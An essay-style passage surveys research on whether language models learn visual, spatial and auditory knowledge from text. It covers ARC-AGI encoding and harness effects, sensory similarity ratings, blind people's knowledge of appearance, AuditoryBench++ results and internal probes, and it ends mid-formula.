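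This puzzle is a much easier relative of those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that a task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of grids, each with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver must infer the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. Evaluators usually write the colours as digits. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine text formats for its solver before choosing comma-separated values.

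The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so replacing them should make no difference. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* by replacing the digits with symbols such as `!` and `?`. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 77.2% and 80.8% of the puzzles with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its average score fell from 23% to 15%. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 had trained on puzzles in the usual format. The symbols may also split into tokens less evenly than digits do, which could lower the score even without such training.

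Writing colours as digits also lets models take shortcuts. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks, the top and bottom objects disappear. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Even when OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid, its stated rule was wrong or missed the intended idea about 27% of the time, compared with about 7% for people.

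The encoding had its largest effect when Beger and colleagues compared digits with pictures. Without tools, o3 solved 77.1% of the ConceptARC tasks from digits and 5.6% from images. With Python, it solved 29.2% from images. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. Digits, the indirect channel, therefore worked far better for o3 than its built-in image input, and an evaluator who used only pictures would have missed most of its ability.

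Part of the difficulty with images was producing the answer. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image tasks but produced correct grids for far fewer. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) separates finding the rule from applying it. Models found better rules from images, which raised final accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points, but they applied the rules better in text.

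Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, found a much larger advantage for images. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 moves without reaching the goal when it was given the opening level of a maze game as 4,096 numbers. It needed 12 to 24 moves when given a picture, and 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run search programs, compared with about 10 for people. Banwait concludes that writing a board as numbers destroys its spatial structure, but one attempt per format on one level is too little evidence for that, especially since newer models play such games extremely well from text.

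### ARC-AGI scores from 2025 to November 2026

The winning team in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A year later, four teams passed 85%, and the winner reached 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the best models had passed 96% by early 2026 (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, uses games on a board of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. The table shows later results that ARC Prize published. The scores in its ARC-AGI-3 column come from different setups, so they are not directly comparable.

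| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| August | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.5% | 61.3% | — |
| September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| September | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
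| November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Although the puzzles look visual, models usually receive them as text. Beger and colleagues note that nearly all ARC evaluations use grids of digits. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that each move in ARC-AGI-3 returns only a text version of the board.

Most leading models also train on images, so their scores show that a model can interpret spatial information given as text, but not that it could have learned to do so from text alone.

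DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is nearly text-only, is better evidence on that point. Its score of 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 suggests that a model can solve most of these puzzles with little or no training on images. But it could still have practised a lot on grids. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the standard ARC colours, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colour code.

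### Two setups for the same games

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency. If a model finishes a level in a moves and the human baseline is h moves, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and an unfinished level scores zero. The baseline comes from the upper-median player among those who finished the level on first contact. Later levels count for more. A model that finishes every level in twice the baseline number of moves scores only 25%, so a low score doesn't mean that it solved few games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

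The harness also affects the score. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 full boards. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced one sixth as much output.

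ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one, and the adapted run cost about $7,000 less, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

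Both setups present the board as text, so the 30-point gap comes from a difference in what the model can remember between moves. An evaluator with only the standard score might have thought it reflected a limit on reading spatial layouts.

*ARC-AGI-3* uses a generic harness, arguing that a specialised one measures its designer's ingenuity. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This is a good reason to exclude game-specific advice when comparing models, but keeping a model's own reasoning doesn't give it such advice. To estimate the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the higher score, though even 100% doesn't show how much harder a game GPT-6.2 could have handled.

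Entries to the ARC-AGI-3 competition show an even larger effect with one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each entry had nine hours on a single graphics processor of the same type. Banwait's first attempts scored at most 0.27, and the finished system scored 16.53. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56. Its agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files to consult later. Frieder also compressed the model and used further training in some submissions, so the difference between the two systems isn't due only to the harness.

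### Graphics code and the blind baseline

*Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SGP-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about the pictures and three-dimensional objects that programs would produce. The model receives only the program's code. The best models of 2024 answered about two thirds of the questions about SVG code correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. When the code traced a handwritten digit, even strong models barely beat the 10% expected by chance. Recognising a digit requires working out the overall path of the line, while a colour may be stated directly in the code.

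Random guessing is too low a standard for such questions, because a model can answer that a banana is yellow without reading any code. The proper comparison is the blind baseline, the model's score without the code. If b is that score and s is the normal score, then

(s − b) / (1 − b)

estimates the share of the remaining questions that the data enabled the model to answer, assuming that the data never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model scores 69% from code, as GPT-6 Astra did on the pictures it had redrawn. With a blind score of 25%, the code would account for 59% of what was left to gain. With a blind score of 55%, the share would be 31%.

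The same check applies to models with built-in vision. If a model still answers a question correctly after the evaluator removes the image, a correct answer to that question is not evidence that the model can see.

ARC puzzles hardly need this correction, because the solver must produce an entire grid. Even a 3-by-3 grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers estimated how often random moves would win and aimed for at most one win in 10,000 attempts per level. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play wins the first level of one public game about once in 355 attempts.

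### Shapes described in words

Some tests describe a shape in ordinary language and ask what it is. In *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024) asked GPT-4o which lowercase letter is a circle with a vertical line touching its right side and going down. The answer is "q", but the model chose "b".

Reasoning in text, GPT-4o recognised 21.6% of the digits and 27.2% of the words in pictures made of typed characters. Breaking down the word results by style shows why it is useful to look for shortcuts. Every success came from two styles that spelled out the word or built each large letter from copies of itself. The model scored zero in the other three styles, where it had to recognise shapes.

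When Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o write code to redraw the characters and then look at the result, its scores rose to 66.0% for digits and 66.4% for words. Drawing also raised its accuracy on directions around a hexagonal map from 8% to 61%, but lowered it from 98% to 50% on a square grid, which GPT-4o could already track well in text. A text-only model could write the same drawing code but couldn't look at the picture, so it would need another way to check the shape.

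McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, tested longer constructions. In one, the subject imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a J to the bottom, which makes an umbrella. Twelve of the 60 items came from a 1989 psychology experiment, and the researchers wrote the other 48 to avoid contamination. A hundred people each heard 15 items and answered without drawing.

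Because some shapes resemble several things, McCarty and Morales had raters score from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted a picture of the intended shape. The researchers' own ratings made up half of the final score, so this test is less objective than ARC.

| Participant | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
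| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

The top three scores are significantly above the human mean. McCarty and Morales also count o3 as significantly above it, but its p-value of 0.0067 is higher than the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to allow for multiple comparisons. Reasoning effort made a large difference. Giving o3 an image generator to draw each step didn't help and appeared to lower its score, to 2.77, perhaps because the generator assembled the parts wrongly.

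The researchers argue that language alone may be enough for a task that psychologists had thought required mental pictures. The human results offer some support. One participant who reported having no mental imagery had the fifth-highest score of the hundred, and vividness of imagery did not predict success. The model results are weaker evidence, because the leading models can take images as input and their developers don't disclose how they trained them. The open-weight models all scored below the human mean. Qwen 3 VL, which reads images, scored somewhat higher than Qwen 3, but the difference could be due to chance.

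### The look and sound of words

H-Test measures knowledge of the visual and auditory properties of language, such as the appearance of letters. The model sees examples from two groups and has to sort new ones, so guessing gives 50%. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) found that some of the strongest commercial models scored near 50%, while people got perfect scores. Adding examples, using step-by-step reasoning and moving from Llama 2 13B to the 70B version made no significant difference.

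Lee and Lim compare the models to Mary, a scientist in a philosophical thought experiment who knows all the facts about colour but has never seen it. Their title is more general than their results, because GPT-4 scored above 80% on the same test, although its score fell when they prompted it to reason step by step. GPT-4 may have been trained on images, so its success is hard to interpret, but the other models' failures don't establish that text lacks the necessary information.

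Tokenization may explain some errors, because a model may receive a common word as a single unit rather than as a series of letters. Whether a word reads the same backwards, for example, can be answered from its spelling alone, even by someone who has never seen or heard it. An evaluator could repeat such questions with the letters spaced apart, and with pronunciations written in phonetic symbols, to separate errors caused by a missing sense from errors caused by the encoding. The near-chance scores also come from models available by early 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

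### Compressing pictures and speech

A model that predicts text can also compress any data written as characters, using a method called arithmetic coding. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them, and keeps the part for the actual symbol. It then divides that part in the same way for the second symbol, and so on.

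Suppose the model gives the three symbols that occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The final interval is 1/16 wide, and its ideal code length is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. For a longer sequence, the length is within about two bits of

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the same penalty that training minimises, summed over the sequence and expressed in bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. The receiver recovers the original data exactly by running an identical model, which makes the same predictions and divides the interval in the same way.

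In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It compressed small patches of greyscale photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

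Chinchilla did this without any further training. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a sound wave usually changes smoothly, so the values in the prompt make the next one easier to predict. A large language model can pick up these patterns as it reads, much as it picks up the format of a list. PNG, by contrast, predicts each pixel from its neighbours with one of a few fixed formulas.

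Chinchilla is still not a practical compressor, because the receiver needs a copy of the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The result also doesn't show that Chinchilla recognised anything in the pictures. A model can predict that a dark pixel will follow other dark pixels without recognising the cat they belong to. Testing recognition would require asking the model what the patch shows and comparing its answers with a blind baseline.

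The same experiments include a cleaner test of learning from text, in which Delétang and colleagues trained much smaller models on Wikipedia text alone. These models made the image and speech files larger than the originals. They had at most a few million parameters, so their failure doesn't show that a large model would need images or recordings in its training data.

### Forecasting from strings of digits

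Measurements taken over time, such as temperature or electricity demand, are also easy to write as text. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote each series as a string of digits and had GPT-3 and Llama 2 continue it. The forecasts were comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of purpose-built methods. The researchers put spaces between the digits for GPT-3 so that each digit would become a separate token. GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3, partly because it split numbers into tokens differently.

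Other researchers then built forecasting systems around language models, with added components trained on the series. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three such systems, or replaced it with a much simpler component, and retrained what was left. A blind baseline would have withheld the data instead. In most cases the forecasts were as good as the original system's or better.

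The two findings are compatible. Gruver and colleagues prompted unchanged language models, so trained forecasting components can't explain their results. Tan and colleagues studied systems that had such components. Their results undermine the claim that the language model made those systems accurate, but they don't show that a language model can't continue a series from its digits. An evaluator who wants to credit a text model with forecasting ability should test it without trained additions, compare it with simple rules such as repeating last week's values, and use measurements taken after its training ended.

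## Comparing models with human sensory judgements

Human judgement is the only standard for how similar orange is to red, whereas a puzzle written as a grid has a right answer. Researchers therefore ask people to rate pairs of colours, sounds or tastes for similarity, ask a model to rate the same pairs from written descriptions, and correlate the two sets of ratings. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, argue that a model's agreement with people puts a lower bound on how much information about perception language contains.

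### A worked example with three colours

The model receives each colour as a hex code, the notation used in web pages. A hex code has two characters each for the amounts of red, green and blue light, from 00 for none to FF for the maximum, so pure red is `#FF0000`. Ratings run from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar). In the data behind the 2023 preprint by Marjieh and colleagues, people rated the similarity of two neighbouring shades of orange at 0.76 and that of red and sky blue at 0.02.

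Three colours make three pairs. Suppose the ratings are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Red and green | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Orange and green | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If hᵢ and mᵢ are the human and model ratings of pair i, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

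Here the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and r = 0.17 / √(0.26 × 0.14), or about 0.89. The correlation is high even though the model rated red and green as half alike and put the last two pairs in the wrong order. Pearson's r ignores the general level of the ratings, and one easy pair accounts for most of the score. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order, is 0.5. Real studies use many more pairs (14 colours make 91), so a high score is unlikely to be luck, but easy pairs can still hide mistakes on hard ones.

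### Six modalities

Marjieh and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt contained three example pairs with their human ratings, and the researchers averaged ten answers per pair. The table shows the highest correlation they reported for each modality.

| Modality | Description given to the model | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequency in hertz | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
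| Loudness | Level in decibels | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | Hex code | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbol | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | Name, such as "quinine" | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | Name of the instrument | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

For taste and loudness, the human data were not ratings at all but counts of how often people mistook one stimulus for another. The researchers converted these into similarities with

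s = √[(p_xy × p_yx) / (p_xx × p_yy)]

where p_xy is the share of trials on which people took x for y. If people confuse two flavours 20% of the time in each direction and recognise each correctly 80% of the time, the similarity is 0.25. A model asked for a rating of similarity was therefore answering a slightly different question from the one people had answered.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how high any correlation with their ratings can go. For the two modalities in which they collected new data, Marjieh and colleagues estimated that the ratings of a second, equally large group of listeners would correlate with the first group's at 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants. They conclude that GPT-4 is on par with people, which for consonants means that it matches the first group about as well as a second group would. A model that reproduced the true average ratings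 of the whole population could do better, because its expected correlation with one group's ratings would be √0.63, or about 0.79.

The three highest scores come from the modalities in which the description is a number. This matters most for loudness, where the tones ranged only from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels and subtracting one figure from the other would probably work well without any knowledge of hearing. The pitch results are harder to explain this way. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart (a frequency ratio of 2:1) as unusually similar, and the models' ratings also rose sharply at that distance. The models could have memorised a table that converts frequencies to notes, so the researchers shifted every frequency slightly off the standard notes. GPT-4's correlation was then 0.95.

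For colour, the researchers replaced the hex codes with names such as "amber" and "azure", which contain no numbers to calculate with, and GPT-4 still reached 0.79. When they supplied only the words people associated with each colour, it reached 0.53. The notation mattered more in a second task, where the model chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours. GPT-4 did worse with other standard colour coordinates than with hex codes, probably because it had seen hex codes much more often on web pages.

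### Did training on images help?

Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as trained on text alone. If training on images had improved GPT-4's colour judgements, its lead over the other two in correlation with human judgements should have been largest for colours. The lead was 0.15 for colours, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants, so the researchers attribute it to better training on text. They also showed GPT-4 pictures of the colour pairs, and its correlation with human judgements was 0.77, slightly below the results for colour names and codes. This test included no worked examples and collected only one answer per pair, so it may understate how well GPT-4 can judge colours from images.

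Neither comparison isolates the effect of image training, which would require two versions of GPT-4 that differed only in that training. Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained only on text. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, describe the June 2023 version they used as trained exclusively on text. GPT-3.5 is a safer basis for conclusions about what models learn from text, and it too distinguished the light and dark blues for which Russian has separate words.

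### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. People and models rated single words on 18 scales instead of comparing two stimuli. Seven scales were relatively abstract, such as how pleasant a flower is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measured how strongly people experience a flower through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the foot, hand, mouth, head or torso. The human ratings came from two published collections with more than 4,000 raters in total.

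The researchers tested two models that they classed as text-only, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. For each scale, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people significantly less than people agreed with one another. The models did not fall significantly short in 16 of the 28 comparisons on abstract scales, 4 of the 24 on sensory scales and 2 of the 20 on movement scales. The six on sensory and movement scales were all GPT-4's. The text-only models fell significantly short in all 22 of their comparisons on those scales.

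Xu and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gives Spearman correlations for some of the scales:

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience by seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models exceeded 0.90 on pleasantness. GPT-3.5 had difficulty with ease of imagining, which this study counts as an abstract scale, so its difficulties extended beyond the senses and movement.

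The size of the sensory gap also depends on the measure. Xu and colleagues also compared whole profiles, such as whether pasta is closer to noodles than to roses across all six senses at once. By that measure, the OpenAI models' agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the abstract scales, but about 0.21 lower for movement. The Google models' agreement was more than 0.2 lower for both. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about how their bodies move, or that understanding movement depends more on having a body.

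### How both results can hold

The two studies test different knowledge. Rating red and orange requires knowledge of how two colours relate, and the colours' codes or names help a good deal. Rating "flower" for the torso requires a judgement of how much a typical person's experience of flowers involves the torso, which people rarely discuss in writing. A model could represent the colour wheel accurately and still use the second scale badly. Marjieh and colleagues also found correlations of only 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, which suggest limited success in learning from text, and they did not test movement, where Xu and colleagues found the weakest agreement.

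The studies conflict over the effect of training on images. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in the size of the advantage, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. But the models in each pair differed in many ways besides image training. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which takes no images, performed comparably to GPT-4, while Gemini, which had trained on images, matched people on none of the sensory or movement scales. Image training therefore seems neither necessary for GPT-4's level of agreement with people nor enough to produce it.

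Some of the low scores may reflect poor elicitation. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how visual each word is had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, which is odd because this OpenAI model accepts images. Fine-tuning it on human ratings of 2,358 words raised the correlation between the model's and people's overall arrangement of 1,572 other words from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58.

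The model could learn from the training ratings how people use the scales, but not which of the new words had to do with noise or the mouth. It must have had much of that knowledge already. The experiment therefore shows that a correlation near zero can be a very poor measure of what a model knows. The knowledge may not have come from text, because GPT-4o-mini had also trained on images.

### What people born blind know about appearance

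People blind from birth offer another way to estimate what language can convey. They are an imperfect comparison for a text-only model, since they have touch, hearing and a lifetime of moving around, but they have never seen a colour. They nevertheless know that red is closer to orange than to green, as *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes. They also tend to judge red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do, according to Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*

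In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They compared how often each group put two animals in the same pile.

| Feature | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with the other sighted people |
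|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Colour was the easiest of the three for sighted people to put into words, and shape was the hardest. Yet blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, when they should have agreed most about it if blind people learned appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

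The mistakes fit this explanation. Most land mammals have fur, and 30% of the blind participants said that elephants do, while 50% said that hippos do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Both groups knew that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

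Language may also lack the information about colour. Speakers seldom tell each other what both can see, so even a colour that is easy to name can go unmentioned. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If they are right, better inference would not close the gap.

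Blind people understand how colour works. A 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that, like sighted people, they expect two bananas to be the same colour and understand why, according to the National Eye Institute (2021). Participants also heard about invented objects, such as a yellow triangular gadget the size of a thumb, and judged how likely another one was to be the same colour. The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way* reports that blind and sighted participants made identical judgements. Memorised facts can't explain these judgements, because the objects were invented.

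Hauptman and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours various manufactured objects have, including pairs of similar shape such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Individual blind people's answers correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted people. GPT-4's answers correlated with those of individuals in both groups at about 0.50. All three gave higher estimates for objects whose colour serves a purpose, such as entertaining children.

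In a finer comparison, of the difference in colours within each pair, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not significantly with sighted people (0.23). Yet it explained its answer about instruction manuals by referring to most of the manuals it had "seen". A model's explanation of a judgement is therefore weak evidence of how it reached that judgement.

### Sounds described in words

Evaluators can test a model's knowledge of sound with questions that have right answers. *AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,732 questions that a model must answer from text. The model decides which of two named sounds is higher, longer or louder, matches a written sound such as "meow" to one of four animals, and answers multiple-choice questions about described scenes. The benchmark extends *AudioBERT* (Ok, Yoo and Lee, 2024), whose two tasks had already shown that language models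 severely lacked knowledge about sound.

The first row of the table shows the score for always giving the most common answer. The next four rows show language models without audio input. Qwen3-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-MM can process recordings but received only text here.

| Model | Pitch | Duration | Loudness | Animal sounds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 52.1% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% |
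| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 55.8% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.5% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 62.2% | 70.7% |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 55.8% | 54.6% | 58.7% | 60.7% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.2% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 62.4% | 54.3% | 53.5% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio 7B | 46.6% | 50.4% | 55.7% | 31.4% | 37.3% |
| Phi-4-MM 6B | 56.1% | 56.8% | 58.0% | 60.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 75.3% | 42.1% | 56.0% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
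| Qwen2.5 7B with AIR-CoT | 83.9% | 54.6% | 59.3% | 71.6% | 82.7% |

No model did clearly better on duration or loudness than always giving the most common answer would. All but Qwen2-Audio did well on animal sounds, which people spell out in children's books and comics. The high scores on scenes are harder to interpret because there are only 75 of these questions, and GPT-4o rewrote them from captions that describe the recordings. A model may therefore be able to answer many of them by ordinary reading comprehension.

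The loudness results differ sharply from the correlation of 0.89 that GPT-3.5 reached in the study by Marjieh and colleagues. The prompts in that study gave the level of each tone in decibels, whereas this task required knowledge of how loud things are. An evaluator who looked only at the 0.89 correlation might credit a model with knowledge of loudness when it had shown only that it could compare numbers.

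Qwen2.5 scored 42.5% on 3,625 pitch questions. Always giving the rarer answer would have scored 47.9%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Qwen2.5's answers were negatively correlated with the correct ones. Reversing every answer would have scored 57.5%, slightly better than any of the four language models achieved.

Ordinary fine-tuning, with no audio component, raised Qwen2.5's pitch score to 75.3%. Ok and colleagues' method, AIR-CoT, did better. It trains the model to mark the places where it needs to imagine a sound. At each one, the program pauses, gets a numerical description of the sound from CLAP (the network used to judge synthesised sounds in the production tests), and passes it to the model through a small trained adapter. The training data were pitch comparisons between sounds that do not appear in the test. Much of the improvement on pitch therefore did not require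 information from recordings, and testing only the unmodified model would have missed it.

All of these failures come from small models, with at most 30 billion parameters. Ok and colleagues describe such tasks as trivial for people but report no human scores. Many people might struggle to say which of two unfamiliar instruments has the higher pitch.

### From agreement to ability

A model could agree with people because it had read their ratings. Four of the six datasets used by Marjieh and colleagues came from earlier publications, as did both collections used by Xu and colleagues. But the pitch data, which produced the highest correlation, were new. The low scores in the study by Xu and colleagues also count against complete memorisation, because a model that had memorised the published ratings would have matched them on movement as well as on pleasantness. Partial memorisation remains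 possible, particularly for pleasantness, which psychologists have measured many times.

Average agreement can also conceal a specific failure. The pitch experiment used 25 notes, which make 300 pairs, and only 13 of those pairs are exactly an octave apart. A model could get all 13 wrong without lowering its overall correlation much. Marjieh and colleagues avoided this problem by examining the octaves separately. In the colour-counting task, the correlation of 0.50 hides a large error: GPT-4 rated tape for scrapbooking 4.75 standard deviations more colourful than its average object, while sighted people rated it below their average.

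Results also depend on the form of the question. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models come up with properties of abstract concepts, as people do in psychology experiments, and found a large and consistent gap between models and people. A rating scale already names the property to consider, so a model can do well on it without being able to name that property unprompted.

New stimuli provide a stricter test, especially ones for which the easy inference fails. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, a model that relies on the kind of animal will choose the giraffe as the odd one out, while one that knows the animals' shapes has a reason to choose the parrot. An evaluator could write many such items after a model's training ended, collect human answers without publishing them, and report results on these items separately from results on the easy ones.

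A model can be right and still disagree with most people. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 55% of blind participants answered that sharks have scales, while 75% of sighted participants answered that they have skin. Sharks do have scales, though they are too fine to see easily, so a model that gave the correct answer would lose marks if it were scored against the sighted majority. The loudness questions in AuditoryBench++ avoid this problem because their answers come from sound levels measured in recordings.

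## Evidence from inside the model

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on word ratings brought out knowledge that the model's ordinary answers had not shown. Researchers can also look for such knowledge in the numbers a model computes as it processes text, without asking it any questions.

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's internal representation of the text. A single number in the list rarely has an obvious meaning, but related words tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity,

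cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Image and sound models also turn their inputs into vectors, but researchers can't compare these with a language model's vectors number by number, because the vectors differ in length and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. One solution is to train a probe, a small model that reads a property from another model's internal activity, to translate between the two sets of vectors. Another is to leave both sets unchanged and check whether the two models place the same items close together.

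### A probe for sounds

Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, trained a probe to match recordings to names. They put the name of an object, such as a harmonica, into the phrase "the sound of …", gave the phrase to a language model and averaged the vectors for the name. Call the result t. An audio model turned a recording of a harmonica into another vector, a. The probe consists of two tables of adjustable numbers, W₁ and W₂, which convert t and a into vectors of the same length. It scores a match by

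sim(t, a) = cos(W₁t, W₂a)

Training changed only W₁ and W₂ and left both models as they were. For each name, it reduced the quantity

−sim(t, a)/τ + log Σ exp(sim(t, a′)/τ)

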